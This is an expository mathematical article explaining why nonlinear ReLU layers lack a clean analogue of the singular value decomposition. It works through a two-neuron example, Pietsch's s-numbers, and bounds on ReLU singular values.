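# Why nonlinear networks have no clean analogue of the singular value decomposition

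## What the singular value decomposition gives for a matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a list of directions, each with a number that measures how strongly the matrix stretches it. Statisticians use it to find the main patterns in data, and engineers use it to compress data and remove noise. A neural network consists largely of matrices, but between one matrix and the next it applies a nonlinear function to every number, and the SVD covers only the matrices. Mathematicians, control theorists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several substitutes for the nonlinear case, but no known substitute keeps all the SVD's properties.

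### Matrices, norms and ReLU layers

A vector x is a list of numbers, and its length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An m×n matrix A turns a vector x with n entries into a vector Ax with m entries. This map is linear, meaning that A(x + y) = Ax + Ay and A(cx) = cAx for every number c. The rank of A is the dimension of the set of its outputs. A matrix of rank one has the form uvᵀ and sends x to (vᵀx)u, a multiple of u that depends on how much of the direction v is in x. A matrix of rank k is a sum of k such terms and no fewer. An m×n matrix of rank k is also the product of an m×k matrix and a k×n matrix, so when k is small, storing these two factors takes less space than storing the full matrix. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 10, the factors contain 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

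Two norms are commonly used to measure the error of an approximation. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest gain of A, where the gain of a map f at an input x is the ratio ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖. *Matrix norms and singular value decomposition* (Roch, 2021) explains that the operator norm is the one to use when the question is how differently two matrices act on vectors. For example, if ‖A − B‖ = 0.1, then Ax and Bx differ by at most 0.1 for every x of length one.

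A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, adds a fixed vector b, and replaces every negative entry with zero, which gives the map x ↦ max(0, Ax + b). We take b = 0 unless stated otherwise. Such a layer is not linear. With a single input and A = 1, the inputs 1 and −1 give outputs that add to 1, but their sum, 0, gives the output 0. Multiplying the input by a number c ≥ 0 does still multiply the output by c. Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, point out that the definition of the operator norm uses only this property, so "largest gain" makes sense for a ReLU layer too.

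### The decomposition, worked for a 2×2 matrix

Every real m×n matrix has a factorisation A = UΣVᵀ. The columns u_i of U are orthonormal, as are the columns v_i of V, and Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. Equivalently, A = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …, so Av_i = σ_iu_i. The matrix sends the part of an input along v_i only to the output direction u_i and multiplies its length by σ_i.

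Roch builds the factorisation greedily. Let v_1 be a unit vector at which the gain of A is largest, v_2 a unit vector with the largest gain among those orthogonal to v_1, and so on until the remaining gain is zero. Set σ_i = ‖Av_i‖ and u_i = Av_i/σ_i. The v_i are orthogonal by construction. The u_i are also orthogonal, as the following argument shows for u_1 and u_2. By linearity, tilting v_1 by a small angle θ towards v_2 changes the squared gain, to first order, by 2θ times the inner product of Av_1 and Av_2. This inner product must be zero, because otherwise a tilt in one direction or the other would raise the gain above its maximum.

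Dittmer and colleagues use the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) to picture a ReLU layer. The squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). These eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, so they are 2.618 and 0.382, and the singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. The right singular vectors are about v_1 = (0.526, −0.851) and v_2 = (0.851, 0.526). Applying A to each and dividing by its singular value gives the left singular vectors, u_1 = (−0.526, 0.851) and u_2 = (0.851, 0.526).

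The first term of the sum, σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ, has rows (−0.447, 0.724) and (0.724, −1.171). The second has rows (0.447, 0.276) and (0.276, 0.171), and the two add up to A. Keeping only the first term gives the rank-one truncation A_1. For the input (1, 0), A returns (0, 1) and A_1 returns (−0.447, 0.724), an error of length 0.526. The largest error for any unit input is 0.618, which occurs at v_2, the vector A_1 sends to zero.

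Boyd and Lall explain in *Singular Value Decomposition* that every matrix maps the unit ball to an ellipsoid whose semi-axes point along the left singular vectors. Here, A maps the unit circle to an ellipse with semi-axes 1.618 and 0.618. But a ReLU applied afterwards moves every point with a negative coordinate onto the edge of the positive quadrant.

### The best approximation of each rank

The truncated SVD, A_k, is the sum of the first k terms. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank at most k is closer to A than A_k. The error of A_k is σ_(k+1) in the operator norm and the square root of σ_(k+1)² + σ_(k+2)² + … in the Frobenius norm.

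The proof for the operator norm is short. The difference A − A_k consists of the terms from k+1 onwards, so its largest gain is σ_(k+1). It remains to show that every other matrix B of rank at most k does at least as badly somewhere. The vectors v_1, …, v_(k+1) span a space of k+1 dimensions, and B has at most k dimensions of output to put it in, so B sends some unit vector z in that space to zero. Write z = a_1v_1 + … + a_(k+1)v_(k+1), where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Then (A − B)z = Az, and since the u_i are orthogonal,

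‖Az‖² = a_1²σ_1² + … + a_(k+1)²σ_(k+1)² ≥ σ_(k+1)².

So ‖A − B‖ is at least σ_(k+1). In the 2×2 example, a rank-one matrix B sends some nonzero vector to zero, while A multiplies the length of every vector by at least 0.618, so the error is at least 0.618. Replacing the first row of A with zeros also gives a rank-one matrix, but with an error of 1.

The argument uses the linearity of B more than once. Because B is linear, the inputs it sends to zero form a subspace, so we can count dimensions, and the output at z is the sum of the outputs at z's components.

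Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, credits the decomposition to Eugenio Beltrami (1873) and Camille Jordan (1874), and the approximation theorem to Erhard Schmidt, who proved it in 1907 for integral equations. The argument with k+1 vectors goes back to Hermann Weyl in 1912. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, rediscovered the Frobenius version while looking for a simpler table to replace a table of psychological test scores. In 1960 Leon Mirsky extended the result to every norm that rotations and reflections leave unchanged. Li and Strang, in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*, show that the same truncation is best in all these norms because, for every B of rank at most k, the j-th singular value of A − B is at least σ_(k+j). The truncation therefore makes each singular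 value of the error as small as possible.

The norm does affect whether the best approximation is unique. Eckart and Young found that in the Frobenius norm, A_k is the only best approximation unless σ_k = σ_(k+1). The operator norm measures only the error on the worst input, so other matrices can do as well as A_k. In the example, every matrix c·u_1v_1ᵀ with c between 1 and 2.236 has a worst-case error of 0.618, the same as A_1.

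### Seven properties to look for in a substitute

Stewart attributes the SVD's special role to its orthogonal factors, its stability, its optimal low-rank approximations and the good algorithms for computing it. Splitting this list more finely makes it easier to compare the SVD with nonlinear proposals.

1. It exists for every matrix, square or not, invertible or not.
2. Its values are unique. The singular vectors are less so, since u_i and v_i can change sign together, and when two singular values are equal any rotation within their shared plane will do. The values are stable as well: by Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix E to A moves no singular value by more than ‖E‖.
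3. Its directions are orthogonal, on the input side and on the output side.
4. Its values are gains in decreasing order, each attained at a definite input.
5. Its truncations are optimal: no matrix of rank at most k has a smaller error than A_k.
6. Its truncations are nested. A_(k+1) is A_k plus one more term, so nobody has to start again to get a better approximation.
7. It is cheap to compute.

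The last property, efficient computation, came late. Eckart and Young warned that "the amount of numerical work involved in applications may be prohibitive", and the algorithm that became standard dates from 1970. For a dense m×n matrix, classical methods find a rank-k approximation in a number of operations proportional to mnk. *Finding structure with randomness* (2009) describes randomised methods that reduce this to mn·log k. These methods multiply A by a few random vectors. A stretches its leading directions most, so the resulting vectors tend to point towards u_1, u_2 and the next few u_i. Projecting A onto the space spanned by these vectors gives the approximation.

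The accuracy of a fast method depends on how quickly the singular values fall. Tropp and Webber (2023), in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation*, took a 10,000×10,000 diagonal matrix with exponentially decaying entries and added noise of size 0.002 to every entry. The noise is small in each entry but gives the matrix a long tail of singular values of up to 0.4. On the clean matrix, the simplest randomised method, with 100 random vectors, reproduced the leading entries to three decimals. On the noisy matrix, it returned 0.270 for an entry of 1.001. Block Krylov iteration, which keeps the results of repeated multiplications by A and its transpose, needed five multiplications to agree with the best rank-100 approximation to three decimals. Even in this hard case, the error can be compared with a known optimum, σ_(k+1).

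### Rebuilding a map and measuring how well each rank can do

The seven properties belong to two kinds of object. A decomposition builds the map from parts. In the singular value decomposition, A is the sum of the terms σ_iu_iv_iᵀ, and each term can be understood separately as an input direction, an output direction and a gain. An approximation sequence gives a best approximation at each rank, along with its error. The errors measure how compressible the map is, but the approximations need not share any parts with one another.

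The SVD gives a matrix both a decomposition and a best approximation of each rank, which makes the difference between them easy to overlook. But best approximations in the operator norm need not build on one another. For example, diag(3, 2, 1) has diag(5, 0, 0) as a best rank-one approximation, with error 2, and diag(3, 2, 0) as a best rank-two approximation, with error 1. Their difference, diag(−2, 2, 0), has rank two, so getting from the first to the second means correcting the first direction as well as adding another. The truncated SVD is a particular choice of best approximations that do build on one another, and without a decomposition there may be no such choice.

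The two kinds of object differ further when lengths are not Euclidean, even if the maps are still linear. In the 1970s the mathematician Albrecht Pietsch set out axioms for "s-numbers", sequences intended to play the role of singular values for linear maps between general normed spaces. *Inequalities between s-numbers* (Ullrich, 2024) lists several sequences that satisfy these axioms. The n-th approximation number is the smallest error of an approximation of rank below n. The n-th Bernstein number is the largest c such that the map stretches every vector in some n-dimensional subspace by a factor of at least c. With Euclidean lengths both equal σ_n. The proof above in effect shows this, because A_k bounds the error from above and the span of v_1, …, v_(k+1) bounds it from below.

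In general normed spaces, the various generalizations of singular values, called s-numbers, can have different values, and Ullrich concludes that "there is no unique substitute for singular numbers". One example is the identity map from sequences measured by the sum of their absolute values to sequences measured by their largest absolute value. Its Gelfand numbers, which give the largest gain left after imposing fewer than n well-chosen linear conditions on the input, stay at about 1, while its Hilbert numbers, the smallest of all s-numbers, fall like 1/n. The SVD also doesn't fully extend to arrays with three or more indices. One method writes them as sums of rank-one terms and another finds orthonormal bases for them, but no single decomposition does both in general.

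Error sequences, by contrast, are easy to find. *Approximation of Functions* (2026), a survey, includes one, the manifold widths, that doesn't use linear approximation. The n-th manifold width of a set of functions is the smallest worst-case error when a continuous encoder reduces each function to n numbers and a continuous decoder rebuilds it from them. The definition doesn't require directions, gains or any relation between the encoder for n numbers and the one for n+1.

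Dittmer and colleagues applied the same idea to ReLU layers. They started from the definition of a matrix's singular value as the error of its best approximation of a given rank, and observed that this definition is "not inextricably linked to the linearity of the operators involved". It requires a norm and a notion of rank, and a ReLU layer can be assigned the rank of the matrix inside it. This gives an error for every rank and a sequence of layers analogous to the truncated SVD, but they saw no straightforward way to extend the decomposition itself.

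## A two-neuron ReLU layer worked by hand

Putting a ReLU after the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), whose SVD we worked out above, gives a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = (max(0, x_2), max(0, x_1 − x_2)).

The layer is small enough to find by hand where each step of the SVD breaks down.

### The image of the unit circle

A neuron is active when its output is positive. The first neuron is active when x_2 > 0, and the second when x_1 > x_2. The lines x_2 = 0 and x_1 = x_2 cut the plane into four sectors, and f is linear within each. The angles in the table run anticlockwise from the direction (1, 0).

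| Angle of x | Active neurons | f(x) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | both | (x_2, x_1 − x_2) | 0.618 to 1, lowest at v_2 |
| 45° to 180° | first | (x_2, 0) | 0 to 1, highest at (0, 1) |
| 180° to 225° | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 225° to 360° | second | (0, x_1 − x_2) | 0 to 1.414, highest at (1, −1)/√2 |

The largest gain is therefore √2, or about 1.414, which is less than σ_1 = 1.618. The matrix A sends its top singular vector v_1 = (0.526, −0.851) to (−0.851, 1.376), and the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, which leaves a gain of 1.376. At −v_1 the signs are reversed, so the ReLU keeps the other entry and the gain is 0.851. The two directions have to be treated separately, unlike for a matrix, where v and −v always have the same gain and a singular vector can stand for a whole line.

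The two gains are still related. Every number is its positive part minus its negative part, so Ax = f(x) − f(−x). No coordinate is nonzero in both terms, so ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(−x)‖² = ‖Ax‖². At v_1, this gives 1.376² + 0.851² = 1.618². The layer could reach a gain of 1.618 only if u_1 or −u_1 had no negative entries, but u_1 = (−0.526, 0.851) has entries of opposite sign. A stretches the input (1, −1)/√2 slightly less than v_1 (by 1.581), but the layer's gain is larger there because more of the result is in the positive coordinate, which the ReLU keeps.

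The table also gives the image of the unit circle. As x moves through the first sector, f(x) follows the ellipse that A alone would produce, from (0, 1) to (0.707, 0). Over the next 135° it moves along the horizontal axis, out to (1, 0) and back to the origin, where it stays for 45°. Then it moves up the vertical axis to (0, 1.414) and returns to (0, 1). Seven eighths of the circle maps to the axes. Dittmer and colleagues, who drew this image, call the parts that stick out "tentacles" and note that in higher dimensions more of the sphere maps to them.

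This is not an ellipse, and the image of the whole unit disc is not a filled ellipse either. A matrix maps the disc to a filled ellipse, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The layer maps two inputs of length one to (1, 0) and (0, 1.414), but the only input that gives their midpoint, (0.5, 0.707), has length 1.306 and so lies outside the disc. The image of the disc under f therefore has no semi-axes that would give directions and gains.

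### Adding up parts

Superposition fails too. The outputs f(1, −1) = (0, 2) and f(1, 1) = (1, 0) add up to (1, 2), but adding the inputs first gives f(2, 0) = (0, 2). Before the ReLU, the first neuron's value is −1 for (1, −1) and 1 for (1, 1). These would cancel under the matrix alone, but the ReLU sets the −1 to 0 before the outputs are added.

The terms of the SVD depend on the same kind of cancellation. For the input (1, 0), σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ gives (−0.447, 0.724) and σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ gives (0.447, 0.276). Their sum is (0, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If we apply the ReLU to each term before adding, we get (0.447, 1) instead. So f is not the sum of two simpler layers built from the two terms, and we can't assign each singular value a separate contribution to the output.

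For the same reason, the values of f on a basis don't determine f, whereas a matrix is determined by what it does to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer gives f(1, 0) = (0, 1) and f(0, 1) = (1, 0), but so does the layer that swaps its two inputs and then applies the ReLU. At (1, 1), f gives (1, 0) and the other layer gives (1, 1). If we know that f is a single ReLU layer without bias, also knowing its values at (−1, 0) and (0, −1) is enough to determine A, since f(x) − f(−x) = Ax. With a second ReLU layer on top, this difference is in general no longer linear, so the method fails.

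The inputs that f sends to zero don't form a subspace either. They fill the sector between 180° and 225°, but both neurons are active in the opposite sector. Adding a null-space vector to a matrix's input never changes the output. Here, f(−2, −1) = 0, but adding (−2, −1) to (1, −1) changes the output from (0, 2) to (0, 1). The set of inputs that give the same output as x also varies in shape. It is a half-line for x = (1, −1), a single point for x = v_2, and a whole sector for x = (−2, −1). For a matrix, these sets are parallel copies of the null space. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate null set at each input, because the same perturbation can have different effects at different inputs.

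### The missing adjoint and the orthogonal complement

The transpose of a matrix A is its adjoint, meaning that (Ax)ᵀy = xᵀ(Aᵀy) for all x and y. Setting y = Ax gives ‖Ax‖² = xᵀ(AᵀA)x. Since AᵀA is symmetric, it has orthogonal eigenvectors, which are the v_i we used to compute the SVD of A.

For f, take y = (1, 0), so that f(x)ᵀy = max(0, x_2). An adjoint would have to turn y into a vector w with xᵀw = max(0, x_2) for every x. The input (0, 1) requires w_2 = 1 and the input (0, −1) requires w_2 = 0, so no such w exists.

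*On Adjoints and Singular Value Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Scherpen, Fujimoto and Gray, 2000) uses a nonlinear Hilbert adjoint of f, which is a map f* with f(x)ᵀy = xᵀf*(y, x) for all x and y. This adjoint may depend on the input x as well as on y. For a ReLU layer, let D_x be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so that f(x) = D_xAx. Then f*(y, x) = AᵀD_xy is one such adjoint. It isn't the only one, because the condition constrains only the component of f*(y, x) along x.

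With this adjoint, AᵀD_xA replaces AᵀA and differs between sectors. Where both neurons are active it equals AᵀA, but the top eigenvector v_1 lies outside that sector, which also explains why the gain 1.618 never occurs. The vectors v_2, (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2 are each an eigenvector of the matrix for their own sector. They can't all be orthogonal, since a plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions. The theorem about orthogonal eigenvectors applies to a single symmetric matrix, and these three vectors come from three matrices.

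We could still try the greedy construction, which picks the direction with the largest gain and then looks only at directions orthogonal to it. The first choice is p = (1, −1)/√2, with gain 1.414. The only orthogonal directions are q = (1, 1)/√2, with gain 0.707, and −q, with gain 0. The outputs f(p) = (0, 1.414) and f(q) = (0.707, 0) are orthogonal, as they would be for a matrix. But f(−p) is also (0.707, 0). Since the orthogonal inputs −p and q have the same output, the lengths of their outputs add directly in a mixture instead of combining by Pythagoras' theorem. The mixture (q − p)/√2 = (0, 1) therefore has gain 1, more than either −p or q. With a matrix, no mixture of v_1 and v_2 has a gain above σ_1, and the directions left after the first step can be analysed separately.

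The greedy choice, which keeps the direction of largest gain p, also approximates this layer worse than truncating A does. Projecting the input onto p before applying f sends q to zero, which gives an error of 0.707 at q. Replacing A with its ordinary truncation A_1 inside the layer gives an error of at most 0.618 on any unit input, because a ReLU never moves two points further apart.

### One matrix, several definitions

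We have so far treated the singular values of a matrix as a single list, but they have several definitions that happen to agree:

- They are the stationary gains, the values of ‖Ax‖/‖x‖ at inputs where a small change of direction makes no difference to first order.
- They are the errors of the best approximations of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- They are the diagonal entries of Σ in a factorisation A = UΣVᵀ with U and V orthogonal.

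For A, all three give 1.618 and 0.618. For f they give different answers.

The stationary gains of f are 1.414, 1, 0.618 and 0, whereas a 2×2 matrix has only two singular values. *Hamiltonian Extensions, Hilbert Adjoints and Singular Value Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Scherpen, Fujimoto and Gray, 2000) derives the general equation for points where the gain is stationary by differentiating the squared length of the output. The equation resembles AᵀAx = λx, except that A becomes the map itself, Aᵀ becomes the adjoint of the map's derivative at x, and λ depends on x.

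The second definition, which Dittmer and colleagues extended to ReLU layers, gives 1.414 and 0.618.

A factorisation of f can't have a linear V, but Brown and colleagues keep the form f = UΣv by letting v be a nonlinear map into a larger space, as long as it preserves lengths and never sends two inputs to the same point. The diagonal entries must then be the semi-axes of an ellipse that contains the image of the unit circle. Many ellipses contain it, so f alone doesn't determine the entries. For this layer they could be 1.414 and 1, or 1.414 twice. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) instead takes maps that become a matrix after an invertible change of coordinates on each side, and uses the SVD of that matrix, with lengths and angles measured in the new coordinates.

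### What happened to linear maps without Euclidean lengths

The same splitting happens with linear maps, as the s-numbers above showed. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions, and its lengths come from an inner product, as Euclidean lengths do. In a Banach space, lengths can come from any norm.

According to *Approximation of Functions*, Pietsch's idea was to find properties that only the singular values have between Hilbert spaces, and then to use the same properties as a definition between Banach spaces. There are five. For linear maps S and T and n = 1, 2, …, the numbers s_n must satisfy:

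1. s_1(S) = ‖S‖, and the sequence never increases or becomes negative.
2. s_n(S + T) ≤ s_n(S) + ‖T‖.
3. s_n(BSA) ≤ ‖B‖ · s_n(S) · ‖A‖ for any linear maps A and B that can be composed with S.
4. s_n = 1 for the identity on n-dimensional Euclidean space.
5. s_n(S) = 0 if the rank of S is below n.

For a matrix A with ordinary lengths, these axioms force s_n(A) = σ_n. Axiom 5 gives s_n(A_(n−1)) = 0, so by axiom 2, s_n(A) is at most ‖A − A_(n−1)‖ = σ_n. This also settles the case σ_n = 0, since s_n(A) can't be negative. If σ_n > 0, multiplying A on the right by the matrix with columns v_1/σ_1, …, v_n/σ_n and on the left by the matrix with rows u_1ᵀ, …, u_nᵀ gives the n×n identity. The right-hand matrix has norm 1/σ_n and the left-hand one has norm 1, so axioms 3 and 4 give 1 ≤ s_n(A)/σ_n. This lower bound relies on orthonormal directions in both the input and output spaces, which a general Banach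 space doesn't have.

Pietsch originally required s_n = 1 for the identity on every space of at least n dimensions. As Ullrich explains, this excluded the Hilbert numbers, and the weaker fourth axiom admits them but still determines s_n uniquely for operators between Hilbert spaces. The fifth axiom excludes entropy numbers, which give the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls can cover the image of the unit ball. For the identity on a line, this radius is 2⁻ⁿ, which is never zero, even though the rank is one.

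For maps between Banach spaces, Axiom 2 still guarantees that changing the map by ε changes each s-number by at most ε (Deepesh 2024, *Approximation results on s-numbers of operators*). The approximation numbers are the largest s-numbers, and the Hilbert numbers are the smallest. Gelfand numbers restrict the input, while Kolmogorov numbers restrict the output. The n-th Kolmogorov number is the largest distance from any point in the image of the unit ball to the best-placed subspace of fewer than n dimensions. The Gelfand and Kolmogorov numbers of a map can differ. *Approximation, Gelfand, and Kolmogorov numbers of Schatten class embeddings* (2021) states that for a compact map (one whose Kolmogorov numbers tend to zero), the Gelfand numbers are the Kolmogorov numbers of the adjoint.

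Any decreasing list of non-negative numbers is the list of singular values of some diagonal matrix. Oikhberg (2010), in *Rate of Decay of s-Numbers*, shows that for any two infinite-dimensional Banach spaces and any sequence decreasing to zero, some map between the spaces has approximation numbers that match the sequence up to constant factors in the size and the index. But an exact match isn't always possible, because for certain pairs of spaces the second approximation number of a nonzero compact map is always strictly smaller than the first. No such map can match a sequence that starts with two equal values.

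The sequences can also differ only by limited factors. Ullrich gives an elementary proof that the n-th Gelfand and Kolmogorov numbers are at most n times the geometric mean of the first n Hilbert numbers. For a single index, Boris Mityagin and Gennadi Henkin proved in 1963 that the n-th Kolmogorov number is at most n² times the n-th Bernstein number. They conjectured that n² could be replaced by n, up to constants, and nobody seems to have improved their bound since.

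Pietsch's axioms don't carry over directly to ReLU layers, because they involve sums of maps. With one input, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, and no single ReLU neuron computes |x|. The definitions of the individual s-numbers, however, still make sense for f:

| s-number | What it measures | A (n = 1, 2) | f (n = 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | smallest error with rank below n | 1.618, 0.618 | 1.414, 0.618 |
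| Gelfand | largest gain left after n − 1 well-chosen linear conditions on the input | 1.618, 0.618 | 1.414, 0.618 |
| Kolmogorov | largest distance from the outputs to the best subspace of n − 1 dimensions | 1.618, 0.618 | 1.414, 0.816 |
| Bernstein | smallest gain on the best subspace of n dimensions | 1.618, 0.618 | 1, 0 |

The Kolmogorov value is 0.816 because no line through the origin passes closer than that to both tentacle tips, (1, 0) and (0, 1.414). The Gelfand value stays at 0.618 because restricting the input to the line through v_2 leaves a gain of 0.618 on one side and 0 on the other. For the matrix, restricting the input and restricting the output give the same number.

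The Bernstein numbers change the most. For linear maps, axiom 1 makes every s-number sequence start at the largest gain. For f, the Bernstein sequence starts at 1 instead, because every line through the origin contains both x and −x, and the smaller of their two gains is largest on the line through (0, 1). The second value is 0, because the whole plane includes the sector that f sends to zero. The Mityagin–Henkin bound would therefore require 0.816 to be at most 4 × 0. For linear maps, changing the norm can make the definitions differ by at most a factor that depends on n, but no finite factor is enough for this layer.

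## ReLU singular values: the error of the best low-rank weight matrix

The approximation numbers in the last table, 1.414 and 0.618, are the ReLU singular values of the two-neuron layer. For a layer f(x) = max(0, Ax), Dittmer and colleagues define them by

s_k = min_(rank L ≤ k) max_(‖x‖ ≤ 1) ‖max(0, Ax) − max(0, Lx)‖.

Here L is a matrix of the same size as A. For each L, we find the input in the unit ball where the outputs of the two layers differ most, then choose the L that makes this largest difference as small as possible. Without the two ReLUs, the formula gives σ_(k+1). The index shifts by one because the k in s_k is the maximum rank allowed for L, while the k+1 in σ_(k+1) is that singular value's position in the list.

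Maximising the error over the unit ball is enough because both layers are non-negatively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by any c ≥ 0 multiplies the output by c. Their difference has the same property, so if the maximum error on the unit ball is s_k, the error at any input x is at most s_k‖x‖.

A larger k allows more choices of the matrix L, so s_(k+1) ≤ s_k. The only matrix of rank zero is L = 0, so s_0 is the largest gain of the layer.

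If L has rank k, the approximating layer max(0, Lx) depends on x only through k numbers, but its outputs can span more than k dimensions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has rank one, but its layer maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which span the plane. With rank two, the outputs of m neurons can span all m dimensions.

### Bounds from both sides

Finding s_k exactly seems intractable in general, as Dittmer and colleagues note, but they prove that s_k ≤ σ_(k+1). For two numbers a and b, the difference between max(0, a) and max(0, b) is never larger than |a − b|. If both are positive it is the same, if both are negative it is zero, and if the signs differ the ReLU moves the negative number towards the positive one. Applied to every coordinate, this gives

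‖max(0, Ax) − max(0, Lx)‖ ≤ ‖Ax − Lx‖ ≤ ‖A − L‖ for ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

Choosing L = A_k makes the right-hand side σ_(k+1), and the best L can only do better.

They give no lower bound, but the proof of the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem supplies one with a small change. Any L of rank at most k sends some unit vector z in the span of v_1, …, v_(k+1) to zero, and ‖Az‖ ≥ σ_(k+1). L also sends −z to zero. The approximating layer therefore outputs zero at both z and −z, and its errors there are ‖f(z)‖ and ‖f(−z)‖. We saw above that the squares of these two lengths add up to ‖Az‖², so at least one of the lengths is ‖Az‖/√2 or more. Hence

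σ_(k+1)/√2 ≤ s_k ≤ σ_(k+1).

The ordinary singular values of A thus determine the ReLU singular values to within a factor of 1.414. In particular, s_k is zero exactly when k is at least the rank of A. Replacing A with B changes the layer's output by at most ‖A − B‖ on the unit ball, so it changes each s_k by at most that much. Ordinary singular values satisfy the same bound.

The σ's do not fully determine s_k, which also depends on how the outputs of A line up with the coordinate axes. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) has the same singular values as diag(1.618, 0.618), but its s_0 is 1.414, while the diagonal matrix has s_0 = 1.618. The diagonal matrix keeps the larger value because its top output direction is (1, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the outputs of A before the ReLU can therefore change s_k, although rotating the inputs of a layer never does.

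Dittmer and colleagues remark that the definition also works for other non-negatively homogeneous layers, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024) took up this suggestion in *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, a study of the rank of gradients during training, and checked that the upper bound still holds. The number of nonzero values equals the rank of the matrix at every slope, although Baker and colleagues say that it rises to the rank as α approaches 1. The argument with z and −z gives s_k ≥ σ_(k+1)·√((1 + α²)/2), which is positive even at α = 0 and meets the upper bound at α = 1, where the layer is linear. The bounds that Baker and colleagues use in their experiments concern the ordinary singular values of the matrix of outputs that a layer produces for a batch of data, not s_k.

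### Layers with known values

The simplest case where the ReLU changes the answer is A = I on the plane, so that f(x) = max(0, x). Both singular values are 1, and s_0 = 1 as well. The lower bound puts s_1 at 0.707 or above, and the averaging matrix

L = ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]],

which replaces both entries of x with their mean, reaches it. Take x of length one:

- If both entries are non-negative, the error is |x_1 − x_2|/√2, which is at most 0.707.
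- If the signs differ and the mean is positive, the error is exactly 0.707.
- If the signs differ and the mean is zero or negative, the approximating layer outputs zero. The error is the positive entry, which can't exceed 0.707 because the negative one is at least as large in size.
- If neither entry is positive, both layers output zero.

So s_1 = 1/√2, while σ_2 = 1.

No other matrix of rank one does as well. To reach 0.707, L must send to zero a vector whose positive and negative parts have equal length, so L has the form w(1, 1) for some column w. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same output, max(0, w), which must be within 0.707 of both. These two points are 1.414 apart, so max(0, w) must be their midpoint. For the plain matrix I, the best approximation of rank one is far from unique, because projecting onto any line gives an error of 1, and so does the zero matrix. The ReLU singles out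 the diagonal because the coordinate axes matter for the layer, though they have no special role for a matrix.

The advantage shrinks as the dimension grows. For A = I on n dimensions, s_1 = √(1 − 1/n), and the matrix that replaces every entry with the mean again achieves it. No other rank-one matrix does better. Any such matrix can be written as L = waᵀ with ‖a‖ = 1. If a has a zero entry, or two entries of opposite sign, then L sends some unit vector without negative entries to zero, and the error there is 1. Otherwise, all entries of a have the same sign, and some entry satisfies a_i² ≤ 1/n. Consider the part of the i-th coordinate vector that is orthogonal to a, scaled to length one. L sends this vector to zero, and its only positive entry is the i-th, which equals √(1 − a_i²). The error there is therefore at least √(1 − 1/n). This bound is 0.816 for n = 3 and 0.995 for n = 100, close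 to the linear value of 1.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which studies networks built from layers of the form max(0, DEz) with D and E of low rank, discusses the same obstacle. The best low-rank approximation of the identity has an error of constant size for almost all inputs. Applying a ReLU afterwards removes part of this error, and for some classes of input the result is closer to the target than the linear map's output. For example, if z is all zeros except for a single 1, and the low-rank product returns the 1 with small positive and negative errors elsewhere, the ReLU removes the negative errors. A worst-case measure such as s_k does not reflect this improvement unless it occurs at every input.

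The truncated SVD of A = diag(1.1, 1) is unique, A_1 = diag(1.1, 0), but it isn't the best choice for the layer. It sends (0, 1) to zero, where the true output has length 1, so its ReLU error is 1. Rescaling the remaining term doesn't reduce the error, since every multiple of it also sends (0, 1) to zero. The averaging matrix L from the previous example has an error of at most 0.707 + 0.1 = 0.807, because A differs from I by only 0.1; the exact worst case is 0.793. Applying A first and then averaging, which gives the matrix ½[[1.1, 1], [1.1, 1]], lowers the error to 0.778. This matrix is a slightly worse approximation to A itself than the truncation is, with an operator-norm error of 1.05 against 1.

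If L sends a unit vector z to zero, L's error is at least 1 when the entries of z have the same sign, and otherwise at least the larger of 1.1|z_1| and |z_2|. That larger value is smallest when the two are equal, at z proportional to (1, −1.1), where both are 0.740. So s_1 lies between 0.740 and 0.778, and truncating the weights gives an error more than a fifth larger than s_1.

By contrast, for the two-neuron layer of the previous section, with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), truncating the weights is already optimal, and s_1 = σ_2 = 0.618. The input v_2, which A_1 sends to zero, lies in the sector where both neurons are active, so the ReLU doesn't reduce the error there. Choosing an L that sends some other line to zero doesn't help. In the sector where both neurons are active, no unit vector has a gain below 0.618, and on every line outside that sector, one of the two directions has a gain of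 at least 0.707.

### A sequence of layers, but no decomposition

Choosing a best matrix L_k for each k gives a sequence of layers max(0, L_kx) that starts at zero and reaches f when k equals the rank of A. Dittmer and colleagues compared this sequence to the truncated SVDs but did not find a corresponding decomposition.

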